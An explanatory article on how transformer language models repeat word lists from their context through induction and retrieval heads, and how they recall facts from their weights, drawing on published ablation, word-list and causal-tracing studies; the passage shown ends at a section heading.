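# Remembering a word list in context and recalling facts from the weights: how the two differ in a transformer

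## Where does a transformer keep information?

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. These models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a sentence, the software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

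A transformer draws information from two places, its weights and its context window. The weights are the millions to trillions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same while people use the model. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, up to a maximum number of tokens. Developers specify the two separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the data sheet for a 2026 model, lists, on separate lines, a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, the date where the model's training text stops.

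A model may write "Budapest" because the word appears a few lines earlier in the conversation, or because it learned in training to name the capital of Hungary. The output looks the same in either case.

### A word list inside the model

*Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022) embeds lists of nouns in a short story in which Mary writes down some words before a meeting, has a cup of coffee afterwards, and reads the list again. One list opens with "patience, notion, movie", and those three words are enough to show what a transformer computes and what it keeps. This example uses the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which has 12 layers and 124 million weights. Current models are far larger but have the same main parts.

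First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2. Common words are usually one token each, but other words may be split, as "sparrow" might be into "sp" and "arrow". The list has three nouns and two commas, so it makes five tokens if each noun stays whole. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers learned in training and adds another vector that marks the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through 12 layers, each of which changes them in two steps.

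The attention step moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights, which yields a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

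Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector. The better a query matches a key, the more that position's value contributes to the output. Each layer of GPT-2 runs this calculation 12 times in parallel with different matrices, and each of the 12 is an attention head.

The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, pushes negative values towards zero, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the original vector. Since no position can use information from later ones, the vectors at "patience" contain nothing about "movie", but those at "movie" can contain information about both earlier nouns. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

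Later tokens need only the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software stores those in the key-value cache and drops the queries, the attention proportions and the feed-forward results. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) explains that storing the keys and values avoids computing them again. In GPT-2, each token adds a key and a value of 768 numbers each in every layer, or 2 × 768 × 12 = 18,432 numbers, so the five tokens of the list add 92,160.

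The text and the weights fully determine the cache, so if an operator deletes it and runs the same text through the same weights, the same vectors come back. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical paper, different tokens almost always yield different keys and values in the first layer, so the exact words can in principle be recovered from the cache. When Mary reads her list again in the story, the model computes new queries that can match the keys from the list, and the matching values supply information about the nouns. Attention heads called induction heads do much of this retrieval by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and reading the token that followed it.

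When the session ends, the software typically discards the cache, as *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The 124 million weights are the same as they were before the model processed "patience", so a new session starts with no record of the list.

The list can also drop out earlier. Some systems use a fixed-width window that moves forward with the text, and chat interfaces can work on a "first in, first out" basis, according to *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers. If the system rebuilds its cache from the remaining text, it loses any relevant information that appeared only in the dropped text. If it instead keeps the old vectors of later tokens, these may still carry some of the information that attention mixed in from the list.

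In a chat over several turns, the model can pick up where it left off because it receives the earlier text again. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* points out that every turn re-sends the whole window.

### A fact with nothing to copy from

Suppose now that the context contains only the words "The capital of Hungary is". A capable model gives "Budapest" a high probability, although no key or value in the cache was computed from that word, so the fact must come from the weights.

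A transformer acquires the facts in its weights by learning to predict the next token. Whenever a training text names the capital of Hungary and the model gives "Budapest" too low a probability, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After enough such texts, the weights turn the vectors for "capital" and "Hungary" into one that favours "Budapest". Anthropic describes this sort of knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text. Much of it appears to be stored in the feed-forward layers, a view that *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) adopts from earlier work. However, Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports experiments in which a model could lose most of its feed-forward neurons with little change in its predictions.

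This fact remains after a session ends, whereas the cache starts afresh with each context. Every user of the model can retrieve "Budapest", and changing that answer permanently requires changing the weights. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, does this. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a full fine-tune writes into the bits that already hold the pretrained model, so new and old data share the same limited capacity.

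### Retention in context and recall from the weights

Retention in context is the ability to reproduce or use information in the current context window. Recall from the weights is the ability to state information that was learned in training and is absent from the context. Researchers usually call information recalled from the weights parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters.

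Researchers have not settled on a name for the information a transformer holds in context rather than in its weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "contextual memory", *AI Meets Brain* (2025) uses "working memory", and *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation memory". *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, groups the key-value cache with the weights under "parametric memory". Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which store each term refers to.

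Zhang and colleagues offer working rules for telling whether a model is drawing on its weights or its context. They attribute an answer to the weights if the model still gives it reliably with search and tools switched off and no cache from earlier sessions. They attribute it to the context if the model can use the information only while it is in the context, and if success depends strongly on the information's position and the length of the text. This last condition is too strict, because a model that repeated a list perfectly from any position would fail it. Sensitivity to position should be measured rather than made part of the definition. The rules also don't settle cases where a fact is available from both places, as when someone mentions Budapest and then asks for the capital of Hungary.

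A transformer also needs trained weights to repeat a list from its context. Armeni and colleagues measured how well models predict a repeated list using surprisal, $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. They divided the average surprisal of the nouns in the second list by that in the first, leaving out the opening noun of each. For lists of ten unrelated nouns, GPT-2's surprisal on the repetition fell to 2% of its original level. For a transformer with random weights, it stayed at 100%. The untrained model had the list in its context and computed keys and values for it, but it was no better at predicting the nouns the second time.

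Recall from the weights also depends on the context, because the question has to be there. "The capital of Hungary is" passes through attention and produces its own keys and values. The two kinds of recall differ in where the specific answer comes from, with the weights supplying "Budapest" rather than "Vienna" and the word list in the context supplying "notion" rather than "novel".

Niu and colleagues tested models on the same content placed either in the context or in the weights. They made up words and attached facts to them so that earlier training couldn't help, and gave four small models (1 to 8 billion weights) 50 examples at a time. In one condition, the examples stayed in the context and the weights remained fixed. In the other, the researchers trained the model briefly on the examples, then asked the question without them. With the examples in context, all four models answered every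 factual question correctly. With training instead, the best score was 0.7% after 2 steps and 5% after 20. One model scored only 4.67% even after 200 steps.

The experiment shows that a text can be fully usable in context and almost useless in the weights. It compares reading a text with a hasty attempt to train it in, so it doesn't show that weights are a poor store for facts in general. The same models know many facts from pretraining, where a fact may appear in many documents and wordings.

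### Notes, searches and summaries

People rarely use a model on its own. The products built around it add other places to keep information, and most of these store ordinary text outside the network.

In the simplest case, search, the system looks something up in a document collection or on the web and adds what it finds to the context. Zhang and colleagues say the document has a dual identity because it belongs to an external store until the system retrieves it, then becomes part of the context like anything else the model reads.

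Anthropic describes how its application handles a conversation that nears the limit of the context window. The application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise everything so far, replaces the history with the summary and then passes on the message. The conversation can continue, but details may be lost. If the summary mentions only "a list of nouns", the words "patience, notion, movie" are no longer in the context, even though the session never ended.

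Written notes carry information from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool through which the model can output requests to create, read or change files in a directory. The developer's application carries out these requests on storage the developer controls. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, starts each session with a fresh context window and loads its note files into it. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes the model writes itself, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

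ChatGPT's memory is more elaborate. Depending on plan and region, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024 and a year later added a background process that condenses past chats. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a stronger version, the purpose is to give new conversations fresh and relevant context.

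A product can "remember" a user's camera or diet without changing any of the model's weights. A program saves the text in one session and places it in the context in a later one, where the model relies on retention in context. A user can therefore delete a saved memory with a click, but can't do the same with a fact stored in the weights, such as the capital of Hungary. A much larger context window would not make saved memories redundant because, as *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes, it enlarges working memory without providing storage that lasts across sessions.

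An ordinary transformer's weights stay fixed while it runs, but conversations can reach the weights of later models. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the user has that setting switched on. This happens through training, which is separate from the memory feature. Some newer designs also change their weights during use. Zhoubian and colleagues list several, including Titans, which updates some of its own parameters as it processes text. The line between context and weights is much less clear in these systems, so what follows covers only the ordinary transformer.

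### What would count as a difference

The two stores are physically distinct, but the two kinds of recall may still behave alike. The same layers process both the list and the question about Hungary, and the two abilities might share most of their mechanisms. Four comparisons can determine whether the two kinds of recall behave differently.

Remembering a word list in context and recalling a fact from the weights can be compared by mechanism, capacity, errors and flexibility. If the two rely on separate parts of the network, disabling certain attention heads should stop a model from repeating "patience, notion, movie" but not from naming Budapest as the capital of Hungary, and damage elsewhere should do the reverse. Capacity covers how many items a model can hold in each store and how much memory, computation or training each additional item requires. Errors on a list might depend on its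 length and its place in the text, while errors on facts might depend on how often the training data stated them. A test of flexibility is whether a model that can name the capital of Hungary can also name the country when given Budapest, and whether that changes when the context states the fact.

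## How does a transformer repeat a word list from its context?

When Mary reads her list again and "patience" comes up a second time, a trained transformer gives a high probability to "notion", which followed "patience" in the first list. It makes this prediction mainly with attention heads. The simplest version of the mechanism needs only two heads, and researchers understand it well enough to build it by hand.

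### The induction circuit

Suppose the context contains the list A B C D, then some other text, then A again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers can supply B:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds information about that token to the vector at the current position. The vector at B now contains information about A as well as B.
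2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the query at the second A with the keys at earlier positions. The key at B reflects the A before it, so the query matches it.
3. The induction head copies information about B to the current position, which makes B more likely as the next token.
4. Once the software has appended B to the text, the same steps yield C, and then D.

Induction heads form in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, because the vector at B must contain information about A before an induction head can find B.

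The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested how much the circuit depends on knowledge of language. They wrote it by hand into a small transformer with otherwise random weights, using a few statistics measured on a trained model but none of its weights. After training on 30 million words of English, this model had a perplexity of 70.5, meaning it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 70.5 equally likely ones. A model that started from entirely random weights reached 88.4, and one that inherited its layers from a model already trained on 100 million words reached 70.9. The hand-built circuit therefore helped about as much at this stage as all the inherited layers. Its advantage is temporary, because models without it soon form their own.

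Commas separate the nouns in Mary's list, so when the model has to predict "notion", the current token is a comma. A comma comes before both "notion" and "movie" in the first list, so matching only the current token wouldn't be enough to determine which noun comes next. Under the definition used by Olsson and colleagues, an induction head may match recent tokens as well as the current one, and the noun before the comma identifies the right place. A list that contains the same word twice creates a similar ambiguity, so the head again has to match more of the preceding text.

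### Finding the heads

To find induction heads, researchers feed a model a random sequence of $N$ tokens twice. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that goes from a token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use a formula equivalent to

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

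where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. For the sequence A B C D A B C D, $N$ is 4 and the second A stands at position 5. With $t = 1$, the formula takes its attention to position 2, where the first B stands. It then takes the attention from the second B to the first C and from the second C to the first D. If the three values were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score would be 0.8.

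The tokens have to be random, since otherwise a head might attend to the right place because of grammar or meaning. Fittschen and colleagues use sequences of 128 tokens, for which the chance score is about 0.008, and count any head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head. Where these heads form depends partly on the training run. When the researchers trained the same random starting layers three times, with different data orders, tokenizers and token vectors, the three models had no induction head in the same place.

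The circuit also depends on the feed-forward layers, though apparently not to store the list. In one of these models, setting the first feed-forward layer's output to zero cut an induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.03. Replacing that output with its average, the same vector at every position, gave a score of 0.80. The heads seem to need a constant signal from this layer, and a constant signal can't encode which words were on a list. Zeroing a feed-forward layer's output could therefore stop a model from copying even if the layer holds none of the copied information.

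The two-head circuit explains the principle, but a real model uses more heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) identifies five of GPT-2's 144 attention heads as induction heads from their behaviour. Wang then worked out from the weights alone which heads can pass information to which others. For all five induction heads, the strongest incoming link was from the same previous-token head. Disabling the five removed 60.8% of the model's gain from seeing a random sequence a second time. Disabling a community of 30 closely connected heads that includes them removed 94.7%, while disabling matched sets of random heads typically removed about 2%. Most of the other heads in the community have little effect when disabled singly, so they appear to provide backup.

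### Repeated, reordered and new lists

Armeni, Honey and Linzen established the design for word-list experiments on language models. They started with 23 lists of ten nouns and rotated each one so that every noun appeared in every position, which gave 230 lists. They also tested shorter lists of three, five and seven nouns. Each test used a story about Mary that contained two lists. The second list had the same nouns as the first in the same order, the same nouns in a new order, or different nouns.

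They ran the test on GPT-2 and on a 12-layer transformer of the same design, which they trained on a smaller corpus, Wikitext-103. The table gives the median surprisal of the second list as a percentage of the first list's, for ten unrelated nouns.

| Second list | GPT-2 | Transformer trained on Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% | 88% |
| Same nouns, new order | 58% | 92% |
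| Different nouns | 96% | 99% |

The gap between 2% and 88% is larger when expressed as probabilities. A noun with a probability of 1 in 1,024 at its first appearance has a surprisal of 10 bits. A fall to 2% of that leaves 0.2 bits, or a probability of 87%, while a fall to 88% leaves 8.8 bits, or about 1 in 450. GPT-2 could nearly recite the list, whereas the other model's surprisal fell only slightly.

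GPT-2 did far better when the list was repeated in its original order than when it was reordered, which shows that it had retained the order as well as the nouns. A model that remembered all ten nouns but not their order would do equally well on both, because in either case it would have nine candidates for the second noun, eight for the third and so on.

GPT-2's surprisal on repeated lists was similar for three nouns and for ten, and for gaps of 26 to 435 tokens between the lists. Changing "Mary" to "John" had no effect either. One would expect these results if the mechanism finds particular earlier positions rather than just making recent words more likely. But ten nouns and a few hundred tokens are small by current standards, and longer lists need to be tested separately.

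A transformer has to learn to repeat a list, since one with random weights predicts the list no better the second time. The ability also depends on attention. Armeni and colleagues showed this by shuffling the rows of the matrices that produce queries and keys in a trained GPT-2. For lists of ten nouns from a single category, such as birds, the shuffling raised surprisal on the repeated list from 3% to 90% of its level on the first presentation. The altered model did no better when the words repeated in their original order than in a new one, so it had kept a little information about which words had occurred but had lost their order.

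### How training produces the ability

Transformers learn to copy without being trained specifically to repeat lists, because copying helps them predict ordinary text, which returns to the same names, objects and phrases. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) estimates that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

*Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak, 2024), a follow-up to the word-list experiment, examined when the ability appears during training. It tested eight sizes of Pythia, a model family whose developers saved copies throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and each was tested at 18 points in training with lists of three nouns. Retrieval appeared suddenly after about 1% of the training tokens. In the larger models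 it began to improve after about 1 billion tokens, levelled off at around 4 billion, and stayed there for the rest of the 300 billion. The two smallest models needed about 20 billion tokens to level off.

By the end of training, every model with more than 31 million weights had lost nearly all its surprisal on the repeated nouns, and the two smallest models had lost about 80%. When the second list contained unrelated nouns, surprisal changed by less than 10%, so the improvement did not come merely from having more text. The timing also fits the induction circuit, since Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in a similarly abrupt change early in training. That match is suggestive, but many abilities improve at this stage.

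The first noun of the repeated list was the hardest to predict, especially for small models. The 70-million-weight model's surprisal fell by 62% on the first noun and 95% on the last. This could be because each repeated noun is further evidence that the whole list is coming again. Induction would also produce this pattern, because the first noun, unlike the second and third, has no distinctive noun before it to serve as a cue.

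Around the time retrieval emerged in training, it also depended on what the words meant. The models' surprisal fell by 7 to 17 percentage points more for concrete nouns such as "whisky" than for abstract ones such as "respite". By the end of training, only the three smallest models still showed a difference, of 2 to 6 points. Copying in a fully trained model therefore seems to depend little on meaning, as the induction circuit would suggest.

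A transformer's last step may limit how well it learns to copy. After the attention heads have found the right word, the model has to turn one vector into probabilities for every token in its vocabulary. Godey and Artzi argue that this step limits both what a model can express and the training signal that reaches its layers. Standard transformers failed their simple copying task when the vocabulary was large. The researchers added a component that can select an earlier position and output the token found there. A model of 1.7 billion weights with this component reached the final training performance of its ordinary counterpart 1.25 times faster. It also relied on fewer induction heads, presumably because the new component did some of the copying.

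### Disabling induction heads in larger models

Shuffling all the queries and keys damages every attention head at once, so it can't show which heads matter. Bajaj and colleagues disabled selected heads in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They tested two versions of each model: a base version trained only to predict text, and one trained further to follow instructions.

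Their first test presents 500 common words in random order and then repeats the word in position 251. The researchers recorded each word's probability as the next token and averaged it over 5,000 random orders. Both versions of Qwen and Gemma, and the instruction-tuned Mistral, favoured the word that had come right after the repeated one. Base Mistral tended to repeat the same word again. Llama barely favoured any word over the others.

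The prompt contains no request to continue the list, so the probability of the correct next word was low even where the model's preference for it was clearest. The highest was about 7%, in base Gemma. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, it was about 4%. Disabling the 100 heads with the highest induction scores cut Mistral's probability to 1.4%, while disabling 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%. Some of the random heads may normally suppress this kind of copying. Base Gemma was an exception, since disabling random heads also cut its probability, from 7.1% to 0.5%.

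The second test measures serial recall, the ability to reproduce a list in its original order. Each prompt gives examples of a list of 14 different letters followed by an exact copy, then a new list for the model to copy. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task. The table shows how likely Llama and Qwen were to follow a letter they had produced with the letter that came next in the list.

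| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads disabled | 50 random heads disabled | 100 induction heads disabled | 100 random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

When intact, Llama copies letters in order almost perfectly once the examples make the task clear, so its flat result on the 500 words was not due to an inability to copy.

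With 50 heads disabled, about 5% of Llama's total, the damage is specific to induction heads in both instruction-tuned models. The results are less clear in the base models. Base Llama did slightly worse with 25 random heads disabled (0.46) than with 25 induction heads disabled (0.54). Its gap between disabling random heads and disabling induction heads then grew from 0.16 with 50 heads to 0.40 with 100. In the other three models, the choice of heads mattered much less with 100 disabled than with 50, and in the instruction-tuned Qwen, disabling random heads did more harm. Disabling 100 heads may cause general damage to the network in those three models.

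It is also unclear how distinct the "induction heads" are from other heads in these models. Average scores ranged from 0.26 in Qwen to 0.54 in base Mistral, and most heads within a model scored about the same. The top 50 are therefore the upper end of a continuum, unlike the five heads that stand out in GPT-2. They are also spread across the layers, since disabling them only in the top half or only in the bottom half had less effect than disabling the same number throughout the model.

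### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of induction heads in transformers. Token induction heads copy the next token exactly, like the heads described so far. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even one that the tokenizer has split into several tokens. Similarly, a person copying "the false azure in the windowpane" can work letter by letter or remember whole words, but has to go letter by letter if the letters are scrambled.

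To find the second type, the researchers used words such as "waxwing", which may consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output at the position just before the word was due to recur and inserted it at the same position in a run whose context did not contain the word. If this made "ax" more likely one step later, after "w", the head had probably carried the whole word and not just its first token. These heads attend to the last token of a word, where the model could already have combined the word's tokens. Most of the heads that scored highest for concepts did not score highest for tokens.

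Feucht and colleagues then gave models a list of ten words followed by a parallel list to complete. The second list could be an exact copy, a translation, or a list of synonyms or antonyms. In another version, both lists were random tokens that formed no meaningful words. When the token heads in Llama-2-7b were disabled, the model could no longer copy the random tokens, but it could still translate and find synonyms. Disabling the concept heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words with either set of heads disabled, because it could use the other set.

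With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have copied, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop in a different form with the same purpose. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient might see the word "canary" and say "parrot".

Two other models behaved much like Llama-2-7b, but disabling token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9b. The two routes also overlap more for single-token words, where token heads can apparently help with meaning-based tasks.

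A model might repeat the list "patience, notion, movie" by copying the exact words, or by storing their meanings and happening to choose the original word for each. A memory test using this list wouldn't distinguish between the two methods. Nonsense sequences rule out the second method because they have no meaning to store, and the model is unlikely to have learned them in training. A test that accepts synonyms wouldn't detect whether a model had lost the ability to copy exact words.

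### Retrieval heads

So far, each item in the list has cued the next. People more often ask about something in a long document without repeating the words just before it. Researchers study this with needle tests, in which they place a short piece of information in a long, unrelated text and then ask the model for it. Wu, Wang and colleagues used such tests in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) to find the attention heads that carry the answer to the output.

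They count a token as copied by a head if two things happen together. The model outputs a token from the needle, and the head's strongest attention at that moment falls on that same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, then

$$\text{retrieval score of head } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads.

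In one test, the needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park, in sunny weather, as the best thing to do in San Francisco. A model with some of its retrieval heads disabled might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them disabled, it gave a fluent but wrong answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered needle scores to below 50 out of 100 in every model tested. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

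Models with short context windows already contain these heads. When developers extend a model's context window or train it to chat, the new version uses largely the same heads, and the head scores of the two versions have a correlation above 0.8. Head scores are almost uncorrelated between models from different families.

Retrieval heads and induction heads are overlapping categories. The induction score measures whether a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The retrieval score only measures whether the head attends to the token that the model then outputs, so an induction head that is repeating a needle can have a high retrieval score. Testing whether either type also helps recall facts from the weights requires disabling the same heads in both context-repetition and fact-recall tasks.

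### Separate tokens or one summary

All these heads read from the positions of individual words, which suggests that a transformer keeps a list token by token. It could instead compress the list into a single vector, such as the one at the last token. Older networks called LSTMs have to do this because they pass a state of fixed size from each word to the next. Armeni and colleagues tested an LSTM with 182 million weights, more than GPT-2 has. After 26 tokens of other text, its surprisal on a repeated list fell by only about 5%, and only if the nouns belonged to one category. The drop was the same when the nouns were repeated in a new order, so the LSTM had kept only the gist of the list.

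Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much of a text can be recovered from a transformer's last-layer vector at the last token. Badger froze a trained model and trained a second network to reconstruct the whole input from that vector. For a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, the second network recovered 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts and 5% in 512-token texts. Recovery from a small transformer with random weights was almost as high for 512-token texts, at 4.7%.

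A better decoder might extract more, but the method does work when the information is easy to reach. It recovered about a third of the tokens from a small transformer that Badger had trained specifically to pack 512 tokens into one vector. A single vector can therefore hold much more of a text than ordinary training puts into it in usable form. Predicting the next token seldom requires the entire text at once, and the model can still use attention to read from earlier positions.

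*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last token, so in principle that one vector identifies the whole prompt. This doesn't contradict the point above, because a vector can be unique to a text without making the text easy to read off, just as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for the full set of vectors, one per position. Only one text can have produced them, but computing which one is difficult.

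Given the vectors from every position, one can recover the tokens with a manageable amount of computation. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so one can run each token in the vocabulary through the model until one produces that vector. Once the first token is known, the same search finds the second, and so on. For the five tokens of "patience, notion, movie" and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about 250,000 trials, whereas testing every possible five-token text against the last vector alone could take about 3 × 10²³.

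The records are not completely separate, because attention mixes in information from earlier nouns. The model also combines some information from a word's tokens at its last token, which is why concept heads can pick up the meaning of "waxwing" there. To repeat the list exactly, however, the model relies on a separate key and value for each token.

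## How does a transformer recall a fact from its weights?

When a model completes "The capital of Hungary is", no earlier position contains the word "Budapest" for an attention head to copy. Research on GPT-style models between 2020 and 2023 produced an account of how the weights supply the word:

1. In the early and middle layers, the feed-forward steps at "Hungary" add information about the country to the vector there. This might include Budapest, the Danube and the Hungarian language.
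2. Attention heads carry information about the relation, "capital of", to the last position, "is".
3. In later layers, attention heads at "is" read from the vector at "Hungary" and bring the requested attribute, Budapest, to the last position.

Attention therefore takes part in both kinds of recall, but here it fetches information that other layers have just added rather than words from the text. Later work supports this outline for several models but has also found facts outside the feed-forward layers and differences between model families.

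### Feed-forward layers as memories

The first part of the account comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, one can write a feed-forward layer's two matrix multiplications, applied to a vector $x$, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(0,\; x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where the key $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix and the value $v_i$ is a row of the second. The better the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds. Attention also mixes values according to how well keys match, but the model computes those keys and values from the current text. The keys and values in a feed-forward layer are weights, so they are the same for every text.

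To see what the keys respond to, the researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each of 160 sampled keys, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that matched it best. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

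The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token was the actual next token in its key's best-matching example up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, but it leaves most values unexplained. The pairs also don't each hold one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token wasn't the top-ranked token of any single pair. The study shows that feed-forward layers can work as memories, but the patterns it found were mostly phrases and topics rather than facts such as the capital of Hungary.

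### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the places that matter when a model recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. In the clean run, a model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third run they keep the noise but put back one vector from the clean run. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that vector contributes:

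$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

They did this for 1,000 facts in a GPT-2 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring only feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

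Causal tracing shows where information about the answer is present during the calculation, but it doesn't prove that the weights there store the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change facts by editing one feed-forward layer. They computed the key that the layer receives for "Space Needle" and a value that would make the model answer "Paris", then made a small change to the second matrix to connect the two. In a test on 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

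Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6% on the same measure, so that result is weaker confirmation than it looks. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, gets right. Many of the facts appeared to lie outside the layers that people usually edit, yet average editing success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. After accounting for the choice of layer, tracing explained only another 0.1% of the variation in success.

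An edit can apparently override a fact without changing the part of the model that stores it. Editing results are therefore weak evidence about where a model stores facts, and the case that the feed-forward layers store them rests on tracing and on experiments that disable parts of the network.

### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

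"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" first examined the vector at the subject's last token by finding the 50 tokens the model would rank highest if it predicted directly from that vector. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position cut this share by about 88%, while removing the attention output cut it by less than 30%.

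If the subject comes first, as in "Hungary has the capital", these layers have no information about which attribute will be needed, so it makes sense for them to add many at once. In "The capital of Hungary is", the vector at "Hungary" could already reflect the words "capital of".

The researchers then stopped the last position from attending to other positions in selected layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last position thus seems to receive the question first and the fact about the subject afterwards.

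For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last position ranked the final answer first among all tokens. Before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention had selected it from many other candidates. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head linked the subject to the answer. Some facts therefore seem to be stored at least partly in attention weights.

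### Several partial answers added together

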